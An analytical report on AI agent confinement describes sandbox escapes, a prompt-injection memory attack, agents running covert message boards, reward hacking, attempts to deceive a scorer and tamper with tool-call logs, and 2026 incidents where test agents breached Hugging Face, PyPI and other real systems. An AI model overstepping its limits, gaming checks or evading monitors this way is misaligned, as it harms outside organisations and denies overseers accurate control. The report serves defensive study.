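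Anthropic fixed the problem with another proxy, which intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. As in Red Hat's design, an agent with an exploit for the guest's kernel might be able to tamper with the proxy. The new check also applies only to Anthropic's API, so an agent can still use whatever services are offered at the other domains on the list.

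### The Vercel Sandbox filter

In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) argues on behalf of the cloud company Vercel that untrusted code can escape containment over the network while the virtual machine works as designed. Researchers later found a failure of this kind in Vercel's own product.

Vercel Sandbox therefore runs its firewall on the host, where code inside the virtual machine can't modify it. When that code opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the requested server's name from the unencrypted start of the exchange and compares it with the allowlist. It lets ordinary approved connections through without decrypting them. For selected domains, the firewall can decrypt a request, add a credential on the host, as CoSAI recommends, and encrypt it again. Tuttle also recommends changing the allowlist as the work proceeds. For example, an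 agent might download libraries during set-up and lose that access before it runs any code it has written.

In October 2026 the security start-up AIR announced a way around the allowlist. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could send an approved server a specially made certificate, a file that normally proves identity on an encrypted connection. The certificate could make the server contact a machine the attacker controls, and that request would carry the stolen data. The sandbox never connected to that machine, so "everything looked fine" from its side, according to AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman.

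Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out, since the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

The filter enforced its rule correctly, since every connection from the sandbox went to an approved server, but the rule didn't cover what that server did afterwards. Anthropic could repair Cowork fairly easily because it owned the approved service and knew what a legitimate request looked like. A repair is harder for Vercel because its customers can approve servers that Vercel doesn't control.

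### Standard parts and custom parts

Anthropic itself built the filter that let Cowork's files out, while the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor held in all three products. Anthropic had half expected this. Before it launched code execution on claude.ai, its reviewers concentrated on the newer components around gVisor and seccomp, because well-resourced attackers had been testing those two for years. Claude Code seems to fit the pattern too, since VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* mentions two separate flaws in the part of the sandbox that restricts network access.

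Standard parts can fail too. In the same week as AIR's announcement, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a serious flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code, which nearly every large cloud uses. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it during a challenge set by Vercel, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing most of the reasoning under human direction.

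Yibelo showed on Vercel's live service that a program inside a virtual machine could read the host's memory. Each network packet returned about 32 bytes, the size of a 256-bit key, and the program could keep sending packets. According to Vercel, nobody in the challenge showed that they could read a customer's files or secrets. On separate machines set up to match Vercel's, Yibelo also used the flaw to break out of the virtual machine and take control of the host. Linux developers have since fixed the flaw, and The Hacker News knew of no real attacks.

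Vercel runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM, which GPT 5.6-Cyber had failed to escape in Trail of Bits' test. The flaw was in the host's kernel, not in Firecracker, and pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's configuration. A customer who had followed all of Anthropic's advice about standard parts would still have been exposed. The advice is reasonable anyway, because many people examine the Linux kernel, while a company's own proxy may have only a few reviewers. One fix to the kernel can also protect everyone who installs it. But a flaw in a shared part exposes many companies at once.

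### Files that trusted programs act on

A coding agent's sandbox usually lets the agent write anywhere in the project folder and protects the rest of the computer. But other programs read that folder, and many run outside the sandbox. A code editor, for instance, may run build or test instructions it finds in the project. An agent that has read a malicious instruction can write a file that such a program will later run outside the sandbox.

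*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings about four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. All three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring agents on developers' computers.

| Product | What failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An editor extension ran a Python program that the agent had altered | Fixed |
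| Cursor | Git settings stored under an unusual folder name avoided the sandbox's rules, and another extension acted on them | Fixed |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project ran commands outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task file that the agent had written | Google lowered the severity rating |
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything its rules didn't forbid, and the rules missed some features of the Mac | Google lowered the severity rating |
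| Codex | A command approved by name as safe could have harmful effects when used with certain options | Fixed; OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agents could reach Docker's background service, which has wide access to the host | Fixed |

Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component would later use. The first four rows fit that description best. In the other three, the developers had left the agent access to a feature, command or service that could do more than they had anticipated.

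The programs that acted on the agent's files were confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler. A reference monitor that checked each of the agent's writes would have allowed them all, because the agent had permission to write to the project. The harm came later, when a different program with the user's full permissions treated a file the agent had written as the user's own.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but judged the flaws difficult to exploit, because an attacker would first have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a malicious project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the flaws, and argues that trusting a poisoned project is the everyday risk these agents introduce. Needing that first mistake does make an attack less likely, but developers often open strangers'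 projects, and a sandbox is most useful when one of those projects turns out to be malicious.

Cohen and colleagues recommend starting from rules that forbid everything and running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. They also want products to record which files the agent wrote and to ask for approval before the agent changes a file that can trigger automatic actions. Asking for approval would bring back some of the prompts that Anthropic's sandbox removed, so it would work best for a short list of files.

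They go further and argue that an agent was never really sandboxed if it can write what other systems will later read. That is too strong, because the sandbox still prevents the agent from deleting the user's photos or reading another project. But they do identify a problem that no sandbox can fully solve, because people use coding agents to write programs that will run somewhere else, often with more authority than the agent had. Either somebody has to check those programs, or the place where they run needs its own limits.

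### Eleven attacks, by principle

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven published attacks on agents and includes a table of the security principles each one violated. The counts below come from that table.

| Principle | Attacks | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: sensitive data must not reach untrusted places | 11 | All |
| Least privilege | 6 | Microsoft Copilot, Devin (two attacks), Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix |
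| Complete mediation | 3 | Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, Terminal DiLLMa |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 | ChatGPT's memory, Amp |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | ChatGPT Operator, AI ClickFix |

The counts add up to 24 because nine attacks violated two principles and two violated three. The paper's text lists least privilege among the principles violated in the attack on ChatGPT's memory, because the app could contact any server at any time, but the paper's table does not. Counting that case would raise the total for least privilege from six to seven.

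In the memory attack, a malicious website or document planted an instruction in the memory where ChatGPT's Mac app stores a user's preferences. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The memory should have been part of the trusted computing base, but untrusted text could change it. Anthropic expects planted instructions to become a bigger problem as agents keep more notes and files between sessions, because an agent reloads the instruction each time it starts.

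The Claude Code mistake in the table is much like the one Pillar Security found in Codex. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted a network command that seemed harmless. An instruction hidden in a code file could make Claude Code use that command to send out secret keys.

The information flow principle covers almost any theft of data, whichever control was missing, so the result for it is less informative than it looks. The result for least privilege is more useful to developers. In six or seven of the attacks, the agent had access that it probably didn't need for at least part of the task, though this is easier to see afterwards because the right permissions depend on the task. The cases in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* are representative examples, so we can't use the counts to estimate how common each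 kind of failure is. The cases also all involve an outside attacker, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent breaks through a boundary without being attacked.

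## What happened when agents under test reached real systems?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of real companies. No outside attacker had planted an instruction, and nobody had asked the agents to attack those companies. Developers run such tests to measure how well a model can hack, so they switch off the classifiers that would normally stop it. Safety then depends on the model's training and on the boundary around the agent. OpenAI's agents broke through that boundary. Anthropic's found an internet connection left open by mistake, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the agents in its tests internet access on purpose.

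### The controlled route out

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Each agent ran in its own container with no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog package service that downloaded libraries for them. Artifactory was in the same position as the package proxy in the seL4 example.

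Many of the agents used the same Artifactory credential. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see what others had recently fetched. OpenAI wanted the agents to work in isolation but had given them a shared mechanism of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

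### Two months of warnings

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in the service. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes began to add their own, and the service became a message board. At this stage the agents were misusing a permission they had, because the shared credential allowed them to write files, and no software had failed.

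By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw one agent using the message board and others getting forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's, and soon they were running their own code inside the service.

The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. Responders investigated and found the unauthorized administrator account. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked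 the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. It restarted the tests on 7 July.

These repairs closed the routes that agents had already used but left untrusted programs connected to a large, complicated service with internet access. The agents found another way through it within a day. Anderson's panel wanted a reference monitor small enough to test completely, and a general-purpose package service is far too large for that. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

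### From the test to Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. They also built a new message board, this time by putting messages in folder names. METR found that this required only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install packages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one of them tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so it went through Artifactory instead. The controls worked as configured, but they made an exception for Artifactory, which could act as a confused deputy. Agents then took over a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using for a similar benchmark. The customer's application required no login. Modal's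 own isolation held, but the container gave the agents a more convenient base on the internet.

The agents suspected that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, held material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's production servers return its own files, including passwords for other systems. By the afternoon, agents could run commands there.

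Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access in several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together). According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Two boundaries had failed on Hugging Face's side. Flawed software let an uploaded dataset run code, and the server that processed it seems to have held credentials for much more than its job required.

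*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary of Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to cybersecurity benchmarks. Many agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs but could not find out what it was. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

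Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts security alerts. The company then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. A classifier that receives only the text of an attack cannot determine whether an attacker or a victim sent it.

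OpenAI learned of its part in the breach while investigating a separate alert. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. When OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach.

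### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. METR, however, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning.

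Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They then spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer and attacked Hugging Face for clues about it. OpenAI had no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

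METR's account of the motive is better supported than Hugging Face's, which had to infer the motive from the agents' actions alone. But METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that its transcript readers made mistakes, and it could not rule out that they had misled it. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on the other model, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

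Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has produced a correct answer for 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Their written reasoning shows they recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack anyway, partly because they were inclined to help other agents.

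The message board also changes what a low failure rate means. Suppose each of 1,200 agents, working alone, has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. By the same arithmetic as for repeated attacks, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70 percent. If the agents are isolated, about one of them on average will be able to use the flaw, but if they share a message board, there is a 70 percent chance that all of them will. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test attempts so that others could learn from the results. Testing one agent at a time would miss both the shared discoveries and these sacrifices.

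Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions by taking over part of the software that carried out their tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, always as a small experiment. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave METR. A log is reliable evidence only if the agent can't alter it, which is Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement applied to monitoring.

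### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site that had no function for setting the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time there. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

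OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing increased as training went on. Agents also shared data with each other more often through channels they were not supposed to use. Part of the training took place while the first message board existed and agents could reach the internet through Artifactory.

A weak boundary during training can do harm even if nothing escapes, because the model learns that getting around boundaries is rewarded. OpenAI's evidence for this is a correlation within its own training runs rather than a controlled experiment. The mechanism is still plausible, and it resembles what Anthropic found when some of its practice environments accidentally rewarded guessing credentials.

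### OpenAI's own cluster

On 19 July, after the breach of Hugging Face had ended, agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some noticed that the machine running Artifactory had a Linux kernel with a publicly known flaw, and they adapted the published exploit. Because Artifactory's container shared that kernel with its host, the exploit let them get out of the container and take over the host.

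In a separate run on the same day, agents using a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had stolen and left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read. OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft, so the keys still worked, and the agents used them to make themselves administrators. The failure was in revoking credentials rather than in isolating the agents.

Agents then gained administrator access to the cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a limited part of the research environment to the internet. The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. An agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data.

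### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of Artifactory that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then removed Artifactory from this research environment. It began requiring a microVM for every workload there and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model. Willison (2026) points out that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

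OpenAI's longer-term design has two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits. High-risk workloads may have no internet access, direct or indirect, apart from a cached service for specific purposes. This network design matters more than the microVMs because the agents' main way out was a service they had permission to use. A cached service could also be a way out, so it will need the scrutiny that Artifactory did not get.

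OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under a new rule, staff are also expected to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may be the more important change, because in June a monitor did raise an alert and the staff let the test continue.

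### The hundredfold reduction

The agents in the incident lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. Afterwards, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. OpenAI says this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness (the software that runs the agent's loop) and system prompt, compared with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to test research models. It reports a similar drop for Codex, to below 1 percent of the original rate, and calls those experiments preliminary.

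This is a large effect for a change that requires no new training, and it suggests the incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same. But OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs, and "can" suggests a favourable case rather than an average. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would have attacked infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten. METR traced the main message board to a single agent, so ten could be enough to start another, although other agents with the same prompt would presumably be less willing to join.

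OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, on a set of transcripts from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Both results concern model-level safeguards, which can't help when a developer switches them off to measure what a model can do.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

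All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. The prompt said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it put no limits on where the model could look. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. None of the models had to exploit a flaw to get out. The classifiers and monitoring that come with Anthropic's products were off.

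In the earliest incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it could not abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four runs it recognized that the company was real but continued, and reached several hundred rows of production data.

The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for another target, concluded that the whole internet was a replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognized a real company.

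Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python packages. To register an account, it looked for a phone number and cryptocurrency to pay for one, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database.

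### How the models explained away the evidence

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that judgement and says it should not have inferred what a model believed from what the model wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection.

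The main evidence comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed each tool result, without its context, to other copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, clear statements to that effect appeared in the model's reasoning in only 1 percent of cases. Early in the run, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then concluded that this PyPI must be simulated.

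The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not clearly change what the model did. When a line stated outright that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of the reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

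In another experiment, the researchers added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more steps after the reminder. Unlike a firewall rule, an instruction can become less effective as the agent keeps working. However, nobody had set a firewall rule to block the connection.

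The internal research model's decision to stop offers limited reassurance, because when researchers reran the end of its transcript, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. When they told it that it could end a broken test without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. OpenAI's impossible tasks and Anthropic's missing target both left a persistent agent with no approved way to finish, so giving agents a way to quit is a simple precaution.

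In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems because every time the models did harm, their output described the setting as simulated, and this time that was correct.

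Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Nobody had written that argument to deceive the monitor, but a safeguard that relies on an agent's own account of its situation can fail when the agent is mistaken.

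Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That seems right, and it makes it look worse that Anthropic and Irregular had not checked every route to the internet before the tests began. A proof that nothing could leave the test environment would have assumed that the connection was closed, and someone could have tested that assumption by trying to open a web page from inside.

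### Internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges between 25 and 28 July. The actions targeted real people and organizations. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the actions occurred in ten of the attempts, and that 17 involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

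About one attempt in 12 therefore included such an action. Without the number of attempts each model made, the split between them can't show which is safer. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had not expected behaviour this severe and saw signs that some of it might be deceptive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in this case, so the mistaken prompt in Anthropic's own tests can't fully explain the model's behaviour.

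AISI's agents did not have to escape to reach strangers' systems, because they had open internet access. Such access makes a test more realistic, since a real attacker would have it too. But when an agent can contact any address, a network boundary can't keep it away from those outside the test, so the testers have to rely on the model to avoid them or on someone to monitor it.

### Causes and guarantees

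A guarantee could have covered most of these failures, though some would have required a different design. For example, taking away the agents' permission to write to Artifactory would not have stopped them from communicating. METR found that they had run an earlier message board by requesting nonexistent pages, whose made-up names then appeared in the shared cache. To prevent such messages, each agent would need its own cache or a fixed set of packages supplied in advance. With a fixed set, the agent would need no network access, but it could not install anything its developers had not foreseen.

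Other cases had more than one cause. A verified kernel would have ruled out the kernel flaw in OpenAI's cluster, if the proof covered that machine's configuration, but it would not have stopped agents from using signing keys that others had left exposed. The table lists the main cause of each case and a guarantee that would have addressed it.

| Case | What failed | Model-level safeguards reduced? | Guarantee that would have applied |
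|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: messages between separate runs | Misused permission | Yes | One run can't affect what another sees, if they share no service or cache |
| OpenAI: internet access through Artifactory | Flawed software | Yes | Nothing leaves the sandbox, if it has no network connection and the virtual machine holds |
| Breach of Hugging Face | Flawed software, then misused credentials | Yes, by OpenAI | An uploaded dataset can't expose other systems' credentials, if the server that processes it can't reach any |
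| OpenAI's own cluster | Flawed software and stolen keys that still worked | Yes | A program can't take over its host, if a verified kernel separates them; this does not cover the keys |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Misconfigured boundary | Yes | Nothing leaves the test environment, if the connection is closed |
| AISI's tests | Absent boundary | Yes, in part | Agents can contact only listed addresses, if the testers give up open internet access |

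## Does confinement hold against a highly capable agent, and what must the model still supply?

Most of the guarantees in that table hold only if the virtual machine or kernel has no exploitable flaws. The main objection to relying on the system around the model is that a sufficiently able agent might find such a flaw. Another objection, to relying on the system alone, is that an agent can do serious harm without leaving its confinement.

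### The objection from growing ability

Every boundary consists of software and hardware, and nearly all software has undiscovered flaws. The defender has to remove every flaw that leads out, because the agent needs only one to escape. The agent can search for as long as someone pays for computing time, and the next model will search better. A sandbox's success in holding last year's model is therefore weak evidence that it will hold this year's. After GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine, Schneier quoted the tester as saying that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent."

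*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports more recent evidence. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins, describes the essay as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. In September, two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Outside investigators also keep finding traces of agents on public websites, so the known incidents may be only a small share of the total.

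*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures occur when principles are not implemented. In the Hugging Face case, the package service did not fully mediate access, carried information between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and gave agents more network access than they needed to install packages. The DNS case fits the same pattern because a DNS lookup also sends a message out.

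Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison (2026), says more bluntly that an open model from 2025 could have escaped this way, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had more secure sandboxes. That seems too dismissive, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. But they also relied on a shared password and on a Linux flaw that, as Green notes, had been public for weeks.

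### What would count against the reply

One weakness of the systems researchers' reply is that it is hard to refute. After any escape, someone can name a principle that the developers did not fully implement. If the flaw was in the monitor, they can cite the principle that the trusted computing base must be correct. To be more than a definition, the reply must yield predictions before the attack.

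A developer could publish a list of every assumption the boundary depends on, have outsiders check it, and then let a strong agent attack. If the agent escaped while every listed assumption held, the guarantee would have been false. If it escaped by breaking an assumption that experts had checked and believed, the guarantee would still follow from its assumptions but be much less useful in practice. Repeated escapes of the second kind would be the best evidence for the objection. The reply would also be weaker if strong agents escaped from small, purpose-built monitors as easily as from large services, or if a fully confined agent could not do useful work.

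No publicly known escape has yet met the first of these conditions. Artifactory was a large service with internet access, and nobody had proved anything about it. The little comparative evidence favours small boundaries, since GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from QEMU but not from Firecracker. However, researchers later found a serious flaw in the kernel beneath a Firecracker service. The reply therefore hasn't been refuted, though it has had little testing.

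The objection overlooks that ability helps an agent find existing flaws but can't create one in a component that has none. Defenders can also use the same models. OpenAI recommends that organizations use their own attacking agents to check continually that key guarantees still hold, because production systems change quickly and people open gaps by accident. That advice is harder to follow inside a leading laboratory, where the agent under test may be stronger than any model the defenders have.

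### Agents that infect one another

Green's larger concern is a worm that spreads from agent to agent, as a computer worm spreads from machine to machine, without any agent having to escape. It would need a text that hijacks the agents that read it, and agents that pass the text on. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will spread such self-replicating injections, although Green wrote at the end of September that nobody had seen one in the wild.

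OpenAI's agents came close to supplying both parts. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. If people's personal assistants did the same through email, Slack or shared documents, that would be enough to create a worm. It could spread even if every sandbox worked as designed, because the assistants are allowed to read and send messages.

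Lemmer-Webber (2026) had already warned of the danger in March, in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, after an attacker altered the software package of Cline, a coding tool, so that it installed the agent OpenClaw on about 4,000 users' machines. Lemmer-Webber called this a first hint of a worm rather than a worm. Anthropic also encountered the problem on a small scale. After its internal phishing exercise, staff shared the successful prompt on Slack. When someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, the staff added a marker string so that they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

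Some simple arithmetic shows what each kind of protection can do here. If an infected assistant sends the text to *k* other assistants, and each obeys it with probability *p*, the average number of new infections is

*R* = *k* × *p*

The worm spreads if *R* is above 1. At *p* = 0.1 percent, an assistant would have to reach more than 1,000 others, but at 2 percent, just over 50 would be enough. Better training lowers *p*, and a limit in the mail system lowers *k*. If the system stops an assistant after 20 recipients until a person has checked its messages, *R* at *p* = 2 percent is only 0.4 and the outbreak dies out. But a benchmark average can understate *p* by hiding a single text that works on nearly every assistant running the same model. With the limit of 20, any text that works more than 5 percent of the time would still spread.

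### How much extra layers help

Any one boundary may fail, so developers add more. OpenAI concluded from its incident that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and called for multiple, overlapping and independent controls. How much these controls help depends mainly on whether they really are independent.

Suppose an attack has to get past a model trained to refuse, a sandbox and a network filter, and each fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

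0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one attack in a million. Now suppose that one attack in 1,000 exploits something the three layers share and defeats them all at once. Let *c* be the chance of this shared cause, and *q* the chance that a layer fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Then

P(all three fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*³

With *c* = 0.001, each layer still fails 1 percent of the time overall if *q* is about 0.009, so testing the layers separately would reveal no difference. But the chance that all three fail is now about 0.1 percent, a thousand times higher than before.

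A fourth layer with the same shared weakness would leave that figure at about 0.1 percent, however good it was otherwise, but one that failed 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons would cut the figure to 0.01 percent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that researchers should often prefer a safety technique whose failures are unrelated to those of other techniques, even if it fails more often.

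Artifactory was a shared cause of this kind, because agents that controlled it could bypass both the network rules and the separation between runs. It also supplied container images for the tests. Agents stored one of their own there under a trusted name, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used that image.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often protective layers fail together, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked.

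| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model acting as judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models acting as judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

where *P* is the share of actions that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The rules and the judge come to about 2.1 layers, and the two judges to about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. Some of the overlap arises because certain cases are hard for any judge, but Yang could not determine how much. The problem may get worse, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as their ability rises.

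Yang's study did not test attackers who adapt to the defences. Someone who knows the rules could phrase a harmful action so that it triggers none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 percent of harmful actions in a set they were not written for.

The multiplication also assumes that an attack must defeat every layer in the same attempt. OpenAI writes that agents facing independent controls must get around all of them simultaneously, but its own agents went through them one at a time and saved what they gained. If an agent gets through each layer once in 100 attempts and the layer then stays open, three layers take about 300 attempts on average to defeat, rather than a million. Layers protect much better if somebody notices the first breach and closes it before the agent gets through the next layer. OpenAI's call for controls includes detection for this reason, although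 in June its staff received a warning and let the test continue.

### Harm through permitted actions

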